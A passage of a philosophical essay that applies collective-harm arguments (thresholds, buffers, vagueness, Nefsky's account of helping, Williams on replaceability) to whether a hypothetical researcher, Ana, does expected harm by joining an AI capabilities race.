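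But the assumption of a single peak is less safe for an AI race than for an election. Ana might think that nearly everyone will carry on unless governments impose a ban, in which case nearly everyone will stop. Her probabilities for the number who carry on then peak near 4,500 and near zero, with very little in between. She could think there is a substantial chance that the disaster won't happen and still have almost no chance of being pivotal. Ord acknowledges that two such peaks would defeat his method, but he finds it implausible that anyone would have such beliefs before an election. *The Case for Voting to Change the Outcomes Is Weaker* (2023), a reply to Barnett, accepts that people have dismissed voting too quickly but doubts that his reasoning fits as many real cases as he suggests.

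Ana probably knows more about the number of researchers than about the threshold. Suppose she is sure that the other 4,999 will all take part. She is then pivotal only if the disaster needs exactly 5,000 people. If she thinks it could need any number from 1 to 10,000, all equally likely, her chance of being pivotal is 1 in 10,000, and the expected harm is 100 deaths. So even if she knows exactly what her colleagues will do, her chance of being pivotal vanishes only if she also has good evidence that the threshold is not 5,000.

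### Buffers

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that people often do have such evidence. He imagines that Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. A neighbour buys the leftover shirts each month and burns them. If Richard ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. There is a precise threshold, but a customer who knows all this should put the expected effect of buying one shirt at practically zero. For the purchase to cause one extra shirt on average, there would have to be a 1 in 5,000 chance that sales reach exactly 18,001, and given Richard's past sales, that is extremely unlikely.

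The unsold shirts are a buffer between what customers do and what the producer does. Budolfson finds buffers throughout real supply chains. Wholesalers sell surplus meat for dog food. Ranchers tend to raise as many cattle as their land and money allow, and if market conditions worsen, they may feed the herd less instead of shrinking it. He says a buffer's reliability matters more than its size, since even a small one can absorb a single purchase if it is sure to be there.

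He also identifies the logical slip. Suppose I know that it would take between one and n extra people acting to cause an effect E, but I don't know how many people will act. It does not follow that the expected effect of my acting is E/n, because I may know other things about how the system works. One could add a premise that there is no other relevant evidence, but that premise is usually false.

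In Ana's case, a reliable surplus of researchers would be a buffer. The calculation with a joining rate of 0.9 includes such a surplus, since about 500 more people join than are needed to cause the disaster, and the number who join hardly varies.

Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, replies that buffers move thresholds, usually farther apart, rather than removing them, and that crossing one may then do more harm. He also thinks Budolfson's example of the ranchers shows only that small changes in demand do little in the short term. Lower profits this year leave less money to invest next year, and they may persuade a rancher to switch to sheep or discourage somebody from starting a cattle farm. To rule out such effects, a customer would need to know in detail where the thresholds are and how many other people will buy, and Hedden doubts that even industry experts know the thresholds.

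He adds that an act can still be wrong when its expected effect is well below the average. If a chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating a hundred chickens, buying one is wrong even if it causes, on average, only a hundredth of an extra chicken to be raised. In Ana's case, the 200 expected deaths could fall to two and still outweigh a better salary.

Richard Chappell replies differently in *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), arguing that a buffer gives much reassurance only if other people's behaviour is stable or easy to predict. Social movements make it less so. Someone who is thinking of giving up meat for moral reasons ought to be quite unsure how many others will soon do the same. This fits Ana's situation well, because her colleagues can also read the arguments that trouble her. If she takes her own doubts seriously, she has some reason to expect others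 to have doubts too, and so less reason to rely on last year's surplus.

These replies do not refute Budolfson's logical point. Hedden agrees that no a priori argument can show that an act's expected effect equals the average effect, and that a person with enough evidence of being far from any threshold need not worry about crossing one. Budolfson's stronger claim, that we generally have such evidence, is much less secure. He did not show it for cattle in the long run, and one would have to show it separately for AI.

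Hedden notes that a person might know neither the threshold nor the number of participants and still know that the two are far apart, because somebody has arranged things that way. Richard, for example, prints far more shirts than he expects to sell. Ana would be in a similar position to his customers if her company hired more researchers than it needed, so that no departure could delay a project. Hedden thinks such an arrangement is unlikely in farming, where many producers act independently and none controls the total. A few large AI companies can plan their staffing more deliberately. But a company in a race has an obvious reason to use the extra researchers to go faster, and then losing one could delay its work.

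Another difference between the butcher's case and Ana's is that his harder-to-reach thresholds bring proportionally larger harms, because he orders as many chickens as he sells. *Consequentialism, Collective Action, and Causal Impotence* (Aylsworth and Pham 2020) shows how the expected harm of a purchase depends on the number of servings an animal provides. A steer yields about 570 pounds of beef, or 4,560 two-ounce burgers if nothing goes to waste, so on their simple model skipping one burger has about a 1 in 4,560 chance of saving a steer. A chicken feeds only two or three people, so skipping a chicken sandwich has perhaps a one in two or one in three chance of saving a bird. On this model, breeding heavier steers would make each burger less objectionable. Aylsworth and Pham conclude that expected value can't support a general rule against eating meat, because the answer always depends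 on the details.

A consequentialist can accept that, but it means Ana can't use the calculation from the butcher case, because nothing makes the size of an AI disaster grow with the number of people who work on AI. If the industry had 50,000 researchers instead of 5,000, but the disaster still killed a million people and every joining rate was still equally likely, her expected harm would be 20 deaths instead of 200.

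### Chances too small to bother with

Some people would dismiss a chance of 1 in 40,000 whatever the stakes. Aylsworth and Pham point out that an average American driver has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing somebody in the next month, and nobody expects drivers to stay at home. They are responding to a philosopher's thought experiment in which each order of chocolate mousse carries a 1 in 100,000 chance that a puppy will be tortured. Their comparison works because the two harms are roughly similar in size, but Ana may be risking a million deaths, while the driver risks one or perhaps a few. At the driver's odds, Ana's expected harm is ten deaths, about a million times the driver's.

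The quality of the evidence is a better reason for doubt. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* argues that our evidence is usually too coarse to fix the probability of a very unlikely outcome, and that we sometimes have good reason to treat such a probability as zero. Ana does lack data for her figure of 1 in 5,000, which she reached by treating the possibilities as equally likely. Chappell's *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* (2021) follows Parfit and lists rounding to zero as the first fallacy. Chappell seems to be right about a case like Ana's, because evidence too coarse to show whether the chance is 1 in 5,000 or 1 in 50,000 is also too coarse to show that it is zero.

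Rounding a small chance down to zero also goes wrong when many people do it, as in Parfit's case of the reactors. *Summary Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* describes a similar case about rescue from the philosopher Petra Kosonen. An asteroid is heading for the Earth, and there are many cheap defences against it. Each will probably fail, but launching a large number of them would almost certainly stop the asteroid. Kosonen suggests that work to prevent human extinction is similar, so people should consider whether they and others together have a reasonable chance of success.

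### Infinite crowds and outcomes without a ranking

Hedden defends Kagan against Budolfson but has objections of his own. He imagines infinitely many people, each with a switch. If only finitely many flip their switches, everyone spends eternity in heaven, and if infinitely many do, everyone spends it in hell. No single switch can turn a finite number into an infinite one, so each person's chance of being pivotal is zero, and multiplying that chance by the badness of hell still gives no expected harm. This refutes the claim that expected-value reasoning can show that taking part is wrong in every triggering case. The objection does not apply to Ana's case, because her industry has a finite number of people.

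His other objection is closer to her situation. A career in philosophy may be neither better nor worse than a career in journalism. If the two were equal, an extra $100 for the philosopher would make philosophy the better choice, but it doesn't seem to. Philosophers describe such options as on a par. Hedden thinks some collective harms may consist of small steps between outcomes that are on a par. A little extra carbon dioxide makes some people less comfortable and others more comfortable, and there may be no exact way to weigh these effects against each other. Each outcome is then on a par with the one before it, even though the last is much worse than the first.

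AI research could have the same structure. One more researcher might bring a cure slightly closer and also leave slightly less time to test a dangerous system. If these effects cannot be weighed exactly against each other, it may be that none of the 5,000 makes the outcome worse by joining, even though the outcome with all of them is far worse than with none. There would then be no threshold at which adding one more researcher, such as Ana, makes the outcome worse.

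Hedden answers with a rule for such choices called Prospectism. It considers every way of giving the outcomes exact values that respects the comparisons we are sure of. An act is permissible only if, on at least one of these ways, no alternative has a higher expected value. Suppose that Ana thinks every total from 0 to 4,999 others equally likely. If she joins, the final number of researchers is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 5,000, and if she stays out, anything from 0 to 4,999. The numbers from 1 to 4,999 have the same probability either way, so they cancel. What remains is

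(value with 5,000 researchers − value with none) ÷ 5,000.

If the full race is worse than no race, this is negative whichever exact values she uses. So Prospectism forbids her to join, even though she knows that joining will not make the outcome worse.

That last consequence is odd, and some philosophers reject it. Miriam Schoenfield holds that if you are certain that neither of two options will bring about more value than the other, you may choose either. Hedden therefore makes his conclusion conditional on Prospectism, or something like it, being correct. The cancellation also requires equal probabilities. Ana knows that most of her colleagues are at their desks, so she can't seriously think a total of 12 as likely as a total of 4,800. Once the probabilities are uneven, Prospectism may permit her to join, depending on how uneven they are and how many of the comparisons lack an exact answer.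 So the objection gives Ana a possible defence, but only if the steps really are on a par, and someone who is sure that each step towards a disaster is worse than the last can't use it.

### One threshold, several, or a rising risk

The single threshold of 4,000 researchers is a simplification to make the arithmetic easier. An AI race might have a single threshold if, for example, disaster depended on whether a company built a system of a certain ability before anyone knew how to control it. It might have several if each new release led a rival to cut its own testing short. Or the chance of disaster might rise gradually with the speed of the work. We can't tell from the philosophy which of these is right, but the strength of Ana's excuse depends on it.

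Kagan considers a series of thresholds, each of which triggers part of the harm. He observes that each threshold triggers less harm when there are more of them, but a person is more likely to cross one. The calculations below test this for Ana by dividing a million deaths equally among the thresholds and working out how many deaths she should expect to add by taking part.

| Thresholds | Deaths at each | If each of the others joins with probability 0.9 | If every joining rate is equally likely |
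|---|---|---|---|
| One, at 4,000 researchers | 1,000,000 | practically 0 | 200 |
| Ten, one every 500 researchers | 100,000 | about 1,900 | 200 |
| Five hundred, one every 10 researchers | 2,000 | 200 | 200 |

When every joining rate is equally likely, the number of thresholds makes no difference, as Kagan expected. It matters a great deal when Ana can predict the others' total to within a few dozen. With ten thresholds, one falls at 4,500, the total she expects, and her chance of being pivotal is about 1 in 53. If all ten were 250 places lower, her expected harm would again be practically nil. But with a threshold every ten researchers, the range of totals she thinks likely includes several thresholds, and her expected harm is again 200 deaths wherever they lie. A buffer lowers Ana's expected harm only if the gap between thresholds is wide compared with her uncertainty, so her excuse is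 strongest when there is one distant threshold and weakest when the harm comes in many small instalments.

Luck complicates this only slightly. Whether a given number of researchers leads to disaster may depend on an unforeseen bug or on who happens to be in charge that week. In *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm*, Chappell calls it a fallacy to infer from this dependence on chance that there is no definite threshold. He argues that there is an exact number of fish that is one too many to take from a fishery, even if that number depends on chance events and nobody could ever discover it.

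If the risk rises gradually, Ana need not look for a threshold. The philosophers Ewan Kingston and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong had objected that small additions may leave a probability unchanged, and gave the example of oil in an engine. A large drop makes a breakdown less likely, but they found it implausible that each molecule reduces the probability by 1/10^25. Chappell answers them in *Emergence and Incremental Probability* (2022). If a drop of 10^23 molecules lowers the probability of a breakdown by at least 1/100, then at least one molecule must lower it by at least 1/10^25 when the molecules are added one at a time. Otherwise, all of them together would lower it by less than 1/100. That molecule need not be the first, since a single molecule in a dry engine may well do nothing. The relevant effect is that of adding one more molecule to those already there.

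Suppose that 5,000 researchers together raise the probability of the disaster by ten percentage points. The average increase per researcher is 0.10 ÷ 5,000, or 1 in 50,000. That is 20 expected deaths per researcher if the disaster would kill a million people. Chappell's argument shows that at some point one more researcher adds at least the average risk, but not that Ana's joining falls near that point.

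Ana has some idea of where she stands, because she would be joining an industry of 4,999 people. If the added risk grows with the square root of their number, because newcomers mostly get in one another's way, the last researcher adds only about half the average, or ten deaths. If it grows with the square of their number, because each new idea combines with everyone else's, she adds about twice the average, or 40. And if the pace of the work now depends almost entirely on computing power, the 5,000th researcher may add almost no risk, and Ana could regain most of her excuse without any threshold or buffer.

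## Can a harm build up without any contribution making a difference?

Expected value gives Ana a reason to stop only if her work has some chance of making the outcome worse. Kagan describes a kind of collective harm, the imperceptible-difference case, in which there seems to be no such chance. Each act changes some underlying quantity by too little for anyone to notice, although many such changes together are easy to notice. He imagines thousands of factories whose smoke spreads so widely that nobody ever has more than one particle from any single factory in view. Together they turn a blue sky grey, but nobody could see the difference that one particle makes. Each owner therefore seems to do no harm, and even a small profit is enough to justify running the factory.

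Parfit would reply that a harm can be real even if nobody notices it. Kagan thinks this may be true of some parts of a person's well-being, but he finds it hard to believe about pain, because pain is bad because of how it feels. He makes the bolder claim that a noticeable harm can't build up unless at least one contribution makes a noticeable difference.

### A thousand switches

Kagan adapts Parfit's torturers. A machine has one victim and a thousand switches, and a different person controls each switch. With every switch off the victim feels nothing, and with every switch on he is in agony. Each switch raises the current so little that he can't tell whether 777 or 778 of them are on. Kagan argues that this description contradicts itself:

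1. With every switch off, the victim answers "no" if somebody asks whether he is in pain.
2. One more switch never makes a difference that he can perceive, so with one switch on he must give the same answer as with none.
3. For the same reason, he must give the same answer with two on as with one, with three as with two, and so on up to a thousand.
4. So he answers "no" with all thousand on. But he is then in agony, and would answer "yes".

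At least one switch must therefore change what the victim feels. It need not be the first, and the change may be small. Kagan expects the victim's answers to change gradually, from a confident "no" to a hesitant one and then to reports of mild discomfort. The only difference between two neighbouring settings might be that the victim reports discomfort eleven times in a hundred instead of ten.

One might object that an observer could infer a difference from the victim's answers without the victim perceiving any. Kagan replies that the answers are immediate descriptions of how the victim feels, so if the answers differ, the feelings do too. He adds that people who miss a difference when comparing two things directly can still find it by comparing each with a third. For example, the victim might not be able to tell 66 switches from 67 directly, but might find that 66 feels the same as none and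 67 doesn't.

If Kagan is right, every collective harm case is a triggering case, sometimes with many small triggers, and the calculation for the butcher's crates also applies to the switches.

### Pain and heaps

Julia Nefsky, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, replied to Kagan in 2011. According to Zach Barnett's *No Free Lunch*, she distinguished two versions of Kagan's argument, a direct one about pain itself and a behavioural one about what the victim says, and found a different fault in each.

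The direct version leaves out the questions and answers. If no switch makes the pain worse, then the pain with a thousand switches on is no worse than with none, which is absurd. Nefsky objected that this presents "a sorites argument as though it were a simple reductio proof". A reductio refutes a claim by deriving an absurdity from it. The sorites paradox is an ancient puzzle about words without clear boundaries, such as "heap" and "bald". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) explains it with grains of wheat. One grain doesn't make a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into one. So two grains don't make a heap, nor do three, nor any larger number.

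Philosophers agree that this reasoning goes wrong somewhere but disagree about where, and only some accept that one particular grain completes the heap. "More pain" may be vague in the same way. If it is, there may be no exact switch at which the pain gets worse, and Kagan's contradiction is a puzzle for everybody, so he can't use it to refute one description of the torture machine.

Kagan anticipates part of this. In a footnote he says that his argument does not solve the puzzle about heaps, since a grain could make a perceptible difference to a pile without turning it into a heap. He relies on what the victim says because a spoken answer has to change at some exact point. Nefsky grants that it does, but asks why anybody should treat the answers as a perfect guide to the sensations. Her example is a device that registers voltage only in whole kilovolts. If somebody raises the voltage one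 nanovolt at a time, the display could change at any moment once the voltage is very close to a kilovolt, probably because of some mechanical or environmental disturbance and not the last nanovolt. Similarly, a victim on the border of pain might change his answer for reasons unrelated to the last switch.

Chappell's *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) answers that Nefsky has confused the last increase before the display changed with the voltage needed for it to change. Suppose the voltage is 10 nanovolts short of a kilovolt when a 30-nanovolt disturbance makes the display change. The display would still have changed if the voltage had been 20 nanovolts lower, but not if it had been 21 lower. So, given that disturbance, there was an exact threshold, and the person adding nanovolts had passed it before the disturbance came. The expected-value argument needs only an exact threshold,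 even if its location is unknown.

Chappell also denies that anything of fundamental moral importance can be vague. He thinks that vagueness belongs to our descriptions and that morality concerns the world they describe. There is no exact number of hairs at which a man becomes bald, because "bald" is a rough label for something exact. Pain could likewise come in fine degrees, with only the label "worse" being vague.

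In the comments under the post, the philosopher Doug Portmore offered fairness as a counterexample. If two people have an equal claim to millions of gallons of water, it is not at all unfair for one of them to get an extra drop, because fairness requires only rough equality, which is vague. Chappell admitted that this was a more compelling case than pain, though he doubts that fairness matters fundamentally. Portmore then suggested that what matters about pain, too, may be whether the sufferer can tell the difference. Chappell replied, convincingly, that someone very bad at introspection might fail to notice a considerable increase in pain but would still feel more of it.

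In *Making a vague difference*, Gunnemyr (2024) agrees with Nefsky that Kagan's argument has serious faults, but argues that the best theories of vagueness still imply a threshold in every collective harm case. On the epistemic view, "heap" has a sharp boundary that nobody can discover. In three-valued logic, borderline statements are neither true nor false, so there is a first grain at which "this is not a heap" stops being true. Supervaluationists count a vague statement as true if it is true wherever one might sensibly draw the line. Every such line falls at some grain, so it is true that some grain makes the heap, even though this is not true of any particular grain.

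But the threshold may be imperceptible. Gunnemyr points out that if only perceptible differences matter morally, crossing such a threshold does no harm that matters. Kagan's appeal to a third setting helps here only if a suitable setting always exists, which Gunnemyr doubts. Kagan could fall back on an idea he owes to Caspar Hare, that two neighbouring settings differ in how the victim feels even if the victim can't perceive the difference. This would save his conclusion, but it is very close to the view of Parfit's that he had wanted to do without.

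### The staircase

Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy argued in this way before Kagan, in 1997, using the case of a man who repeatedly turns up his own pain by steps too small to feel. Barnett restates this kind of argument with a thirsty traveller, who has to say whether she is in pain with no water, with one drop, with two, and so on up to a pint. Nefsky's objections apply to the traveller as much as to Kagan's victim, so Barnett looks for an argument that doesn't proceed drop by drop. He wants to refute the principle that adding or removing a single drop can't, on its own, make anyone's suffering better or worse.

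He imagines a staircase with ten thousand steps and a traveller on each. The canteen on the lowest step holds one drop, the next holds two, and so on up to ten thousand drops, or a full pint. The travellers all feel thirst in exactly the same way. Before anybody drinks, the traveller on the lowest step proposes that she go to the top and everyone else move down one.

1. Each of the other 9,999 travellers loses one drop, so by the principle none of them suffers more.
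2. The traveller from the lowest step gets a pint instead of a drop, so she suffers much less.
3. If one person suffers much less and nobody suffers more, there is less suffering in total.
4. But there is still one traveller on each step, and they all feel thirst alike, so the total should be the same as before.

To avoid the contradiction, one has to give up the principle. Barnett's argument takes no more than one drop from each person and doesn't depend on what anyone says, so neither of Nefsky's objections applies to it directly. A critic could object that the staircase still contains every amount from a drop to a pint, and that Barnett has only spread the sorites series over ten thousand people, but would then have to reject the third or fourth step, and both are very hard to deny. In another version of Barnett's argument, somebody divides 5,000 pints in the best possible way, then improves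 on that division by taking a drop from everyone who has any water and giving all the collected drops to one person. This version is less persuasive, because suffering may be too imprecise for any division to count as the best.

Barnett concludes that if an altruist keeps his pint, the travellers will suffer more. But the staircase argument shows only that at least one drop makes a difference. If ten thousand identical men had 6,000 drops each, one more pint would give each of them his 6,001st drop, and that drop might do nothing. The altruist can't know this, though, so his pint still has an expected benefit. Real men also differ in size and thirst, so the extra drop would probably help at least one of them.

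A tiny effect can be real and still count for less than its size suggests. Suppose we can either give Zoe, who has no water, a full pint, or give ten thousand other people one extra drop each. Alex Voorhoeve holds that a weak claim counts against a strong one only if the person with the weak claim would be permitted to put it ahead of the strong one. Nobody may take a drop for herself if that would deprive someone else of a pint, so on this view Zoe should get the pint, however many people miss out on a drop. Barnett leaves open whether this is right. If it is, Ana could discount some harm that her work spreads very thinly, such as a slight annoyance to a billion users, when weighing it against something serious.

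### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky's own solution does not require any drop or switch to make a difference. She argues in *The Problem of Collective Impact* that an act can help to bring about an outcome without making a difference to it, and she had already rejected the contrary assumption in her dissertation, *The Morality of Collective Harm*. Her example is a person who votes for Hillary Clinton against Donald Trump. The voter thinks her ballot does something towards a Clinton victory, without supposing that the result will depend on it, and Nefsky believes that the voter is right.

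But not every causal contribution helps. Fanciullo's *What Is the Point of Helping?* recounts Nefsky's example of a driver whose parking meter already has enough money to last until six, when parking becomes free. She adds more coins anyway. The police see that the meter runs past six and don't give her a ticket. Her coins are part of the reason she gets no ticket, but they are superfluous, because she was never at risk of getting one for lack of money in the meter.

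Nefsky published her account of helping in 2017. It concerns acts that could be part of what causes an outcome. Such an act can help if, at the time the person acts,

1. the outcome may come about,
2. it may also fail to come about, and
3. if it fails, this may be at least partly because too few people acted in that way.

In the Drops of Water, an altruist's pint could be part of what relieves the men's thirst. When he decides whether to pour, the men may or may not get relief, and if they don't, it may be partly because too few people poured. So his pint can help, even if no man would feel the loss of a drop. If a rescue party were certain to reach the men with enough water, the pint would be superfluous. According to *The problem of collective impact* (Asker, 2023), Nefsky thinks the reason to help is stronger the more the outcome matters, the larger the part the act could play in it, and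 the closer the chances are to even.

In Ana's case, the act is her refusal to do capabilities research and the outcome is avoiding disaster. If the technology's course is already fixed, as the essay from Mechanize maintains, her refusal is superfluous. If disaster could still be avoided, but could also happen partly because too few researchers refused, her refusal can help. She doesn't need to know where any threshold lies, so the account is attractive to someone who distrusts the calculations about being pivotal.

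Fanciullo tests the account by replacing the other altruists with a machine that will release either 9,999 pints into the cart or none. The one remaining altruist has a pint to add. Fanciullo suspects most people would see no point in adding it, because the machine alone settles whether the men get relief. But Nefsky's conditions seem to hold, since the men may stay thirsty for lack of water. Nefsky could reply that her conditions are about acts, and a machine doesn't act. Fanciullo then imagines 9,999 separate machines, each as likely to add its pint as one of the original altruists. If that reply is right, the remaining altruist has no reason to add his own pint, even if everyone else on Earth is dying of thirst in the desert. But he would have a reason if the other contributors were selfish people on a slippery floor who would probably spill their water into the cart by accident, because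 they at least act.

It is hard to see why these differences should matter when the pint does the same thing in each case. Parfit had asked much the same question about water from a gutter. Nefsky could drop the restriction to acts and accept that there is a reason to help in all these cases, but she would then have to accept it for the single machine too. Ana may be in a similar situation. If only a government ban can stop the race, and a ban would stop it whatever she does, her refusal is like adding a pint in the single-machine case.

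Asker argues that Nefsky's criticisms of other theories also apply to her own. Nefsky objects that expected value sometimes gives only a weak reason to act, which a little pleasure or convenience can outweigh. Asker replies that reasons to help can be just as weak. A law could shut down factory farms without any help from consumers, and a boycott could fail because producers found new markets. So the reason to refuse one chicken rests on a small chance of playing a small part in ending factory farming. Nefsky might insist that the mere possibility of helping gives a strong reason, but a defender of expected value could then say the same about the possibility of making a difference.

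Asker also asks which acts count as the relevant kind. Counting only acts of pouring a pint leaves out someone who pours nine tenths of one, while counting any act of pouring water includes someone who adds a single drop. Nefsky has herself criticised a rival theory for giving people as much reason to add a drop as a pint. Nefsky can answer that larger contributions give stronger reasons, and Asker thinks this reply removes much of the difficulty. But Ana would still have to decide whether refusing one project, or working an hour less each week, is the kind of act that could help. Asker thinks the account may work where the contributors largely settle the outcome between them, and other collective harms may need other explanations.

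### Risks that nobody feels

The arguments about switches and drops are difficult because pain and thirst are feelings. Ana is worried about people dying, and whether a million people die does not depend on where anyone draws the boundary of "more pain". If her work raises the probability of a disaster by 1 in 50,000, the expected number of deaths rises even though nobody will notice the change. One can accept this and still think Nefsky was right about the torture machine.

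Vagueness matters more for harms that build up gradually in society. AI might slowly make people worse at thinking for themselves, or make public debate less honest. There is no exact point at which a debate becomes dishonest, and one improvement to a chatbot might make no detectable difference. Showing that Ana shares responsibility for a harm like that would require something like Barnett's argument or Nefsky's account of helping.

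Nefsky could accept much of this. In *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, she grants that even one car journey has some tiny chance of making the harm from climate change worse. But she would want evidence that Ana raises the risk. She says one ordinary act might raise the sea by a trillionth of a metre without making the effects of the rising sea any worse. Likewise, Ana might make a model slightly more capable without making a disaster any more likely.

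She also agrees with Budolfson that if one person doesn't drive, the world will nearly always reach the same level of emissions an imperceptible moment later. John Broome had replied that the atmosphere is chaotic, so even a tiny delay could change where a storm strikes or how severe it is. Nefsky answers that such a change is as likely to be for the better as for the worse. Delay could matter more in Ana's case. If her absence put off the deaths of eight billion people by an hour, they would together live more than 900,000 extra years. Whether one researcher could cause a delay of that length is a factual question.

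Nefsky's main objection to the expected-value approach is a dilemma about two drivers. Ms Lavish takes her large car out for pleasure every Sunday, often flies away for the weekend and heats an indoor swimming pool. Ms Green lives in a tiny flat, hardly ever travels and very occasionally drives to the woods for a walk. If the chance that a single drive does harm is small enough, the approach permits all of Lavish's drives. If the chance is large enough for the approach to condemn them, it also condemns Green's trip to the woods, because one of Lavish's drives can produce the same emissions and the same pleasure as Green's. Defenders of expected value can say that Lavish does wrong far more often, but Nefsky finds it implausible that Green does wrong at all.

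We can construct a similar pair in AI. Suppose a year of Ana's capabilities work has a 1 in 5,000 chance of triggering a million deaths, with the risk spread evenly over 500 half-days. The year then carries 200 expected deaths, or 0.4 per half-day. A safety researcher who spends one afternoon helping to speed up a model's training does as much expected harm as Ana does in an afternoon. Nefsky's view of Green suggests that the safety researcher does nothing wrong. But 0.4 expected deaths is more than twice the expected harm of pulling the trigger once in Venkatesh's gun example, so condemning the researcher's afternoon of work seems much less absurd than condemning a walk in the woods.

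The chance of disaster from that afternoon is only 1 in 2.5 million, and Nefsky says that strict demands are out of place when an act has no more than a tiny chance of making a difference. Parfit's example of the nuclear engineer gives good reason to doubt this when a million lives are at stake. But Nefsky's dilemma still has force if the true chance is far smaller. If it were a million times smaller, expected value would hardly count against either the safety researcher's afternoon or a whole year of Ana's work.

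Nefsky instead proposes an "imperfect obligation" not to act in the harmful way too much over time. Green meets this obligation and Lavish doesn't, even if no single drive of Lavish's is wrong. How much is too much depends on the details, and the limit could be very strict. She adds that the obligation may take a different form when people have only one chance to contribute. In an election, for example, doing one's fair share might only require voting. Accepting a job in AI is partly like this, since Ana may get few chances to make that choice, but she also chooses each day whether to keep working there. An imperfect obligation could allow the safety researcher an occasional afternoon of capabilities work, but Ana does that work every day, which puts her in Lavish's position.

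## Does it matter that someone else would do the work?

Ana's figure of 200 expected deaths rested on the assumption that nobody from outside would replace a researcher who stayed away. But companies do hire replacements, and the replacement may be worse. The best-known example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams's attack on utilitarianism in *Utilitarianism For and Against* (1973), in which J. J. C. Smart defends the theory.

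George has just taken a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that does research into chemical and biological warfare. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that if he refuses, the job will certainly go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and would probably pursue the research more zealously. The older man admits he is helping George partly because this rival alarms him.

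Glover's scientist could say only that his refusal would change nothing. George has a stronger case for taking the job, since refusing would probably speed up the weapons research and would certainly leave his family poor.

### What Williams wanted to show

Utilitarians hold that people ought to do whatever produces the most well-being overall. They must therefore tell George to take the job, and Williams adds that they must think the answer obvious. He thought it was the wrong answer. In a companion case, Jim is on a botanical expedition when he comes upon soldiers who are about to shoot twenty captives. If Jim shoots one, the captain will free the other nineteen. If he refuses, a soldier called Pedro will shoot them all. Here Williams thought the utilitarians were probably right that Jim should shoot the one captive.

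Williams objects to how utilitarians reach their answers. Because they care only about which states of affairs come about, they hold people just as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. He calls this negative responsibility, and thinks it leaves out the idea that "each of us is specially responsible for what he does". If Jim refuses, Pedro will kill twenty people he would not otherwise have killed. But Jim doesn't make Pedro shoot. Jim's refusal only leaves Pedro the opportunity to carry out his own intentions.

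Williams uses the word "commitments" for the projects around which a person has built his life. George's opposition to chemical weapons may be one. A utilitarian asks him to treat it as one satisfaction among many, and to set it aside because a zealous stranger wants the same job. Williams calls this an attack on George's integrity. In *Williams's Integrity Objection as a Psychological Problem*, Venkatesh (2024) takes integrity here to mean the unity between a person, his projects and his actions.

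A utilitarian might try to justify George's refusal by its side effects, as Glover did with his scientist. Williams distrusts this move. He says some of the effects utilitarians suggest are so implausible that nobody would accept them if they didn't lead to the respectable answer. George is too obscure for his refusal to set a precedent. If taking the job is right by utilitarian standards, his distress at taking it is irrational by those standards, and a strict utilitarian should give it little or no weight.

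Venkatesh reviews several utilitarian replies to Williams. R. M. Hare took the cases of George and Jim to be counterexamples, but Williams later denied that he was trying to refute a theory by counterexample. Elizabeth Ashford argues that any plausible moral theory will require people to set aside their commitments in an emergency, and that emergencies are common in a world with such extremes of wealth and poverty. Peter Railton points out that commitments may be closely linked to the self, so even someone who cares only about happiness would not give them up lightly.

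Venkatesh develops Railton's point. George's opposition to chemical weapons would influence how he votes, which marches he joins and what he says in conversation, perhaps for decades. The job would probably bar him from campaigning and give him an interest in changing his mind. A utilitarian has to weigh all this against the good of keeping the rival out, and will tell George to accept only if that good is very large. But Venkatesh concedes part of the objection. Utilitarians must be ready to give up any project when doing so would produce more good, and a person with a commitment doesn't see it that way. He suggests that utilitarians should admit this and argue that their way of thinking is better.

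Williams's argument is less useful to Ana than to George because she has already taken the job. If she has built her life around preventing an AI disaster, the argument gives her a reason to leave, even if a keener colleague replaces her. But if she has built it around the research itself, the same argument seems to support her staying.

### When the threshold is crossed either way

In his earlier paper on inefficacy, Venkatesh sets integrity aside and makes the rival chemist exactly as good as George. The research goes ahead if anyone takes the post, so taking it crosses the kind of threshold Kagan's argument requires. But even if Kagan and Barnett are right that tiny contributions make some expected difference, George's makes none, because his rival would take the post if he didn't.

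A small formula covers less perfect replacements. Let H be the expected harm of Ana's work if her post would otherwise stay empty. Let q be the probability that the company would fill the post, and let r be the harm that her successor would do, as a multiple of hers. The expected harm of her taking the job is then

H − qrH = H(1 − qr).

With H at 200 deaths, the results are as follows.

| Chance that the company fills the post (q) | Successor's harm compared with Ana's (r) | Expected deaths that Ana adds |
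|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 200 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 56 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 20 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | −16 |

In the last row, she prevents deaths by taking the job. People who argue that careful people should hold such posts have this case in mind. The formula assumes that her successor would do no harm if he didn't take the job. If he would come from a similar post at a rival company, that company would also have to replace him, and the calculation would have to include every vacancy that followed.

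Venkatesh considers a version of the case in which George can't be sure that anyone else would accept the job, so taking it appears to do some expected harm. Venkatesh answers that another chemist might do more dangerous research and that George may need the salary more. These possibilities might cancel out the chance of the post staying empty, but it would be a coincidence if they did. If we ignore the salary, they cancel exactly only when qr = 1, for example if there is an 80 per cent chance of a successor who would do 25 per cent more harm. Ana isn't entitled to assume such a balance without checking.

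He also thinks that replacement is usually partial. Other people may burn much of the fuel that one household saves, but some may stay in the ground, and burning fuel more slowly may do less harm. Cutting one's own emissions by a tonne therefore probably cuts the total by less than a tonne. Broome put the expected harm of a drive in a large car at one dollar. If others would make up 60 per cent of any emissions the driver avoided, the figure falls to 40 cents, and the driver's pleasure may outweigh it, even though it would be better if everybody drove less. A similar discount makes less difference in Ana's case because the initial harm is much larger. Even with a 90 per cent chance that an equally harmful successor would take over, she still has 20 expected deaths to weigh against her salary.

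Some environmentalists buy emission permits and leave them unused so that nobody else can have them. Ana could not honestly do the same with a job, since she would have to take it and secretly not do the work.

### Why markets fill the gap

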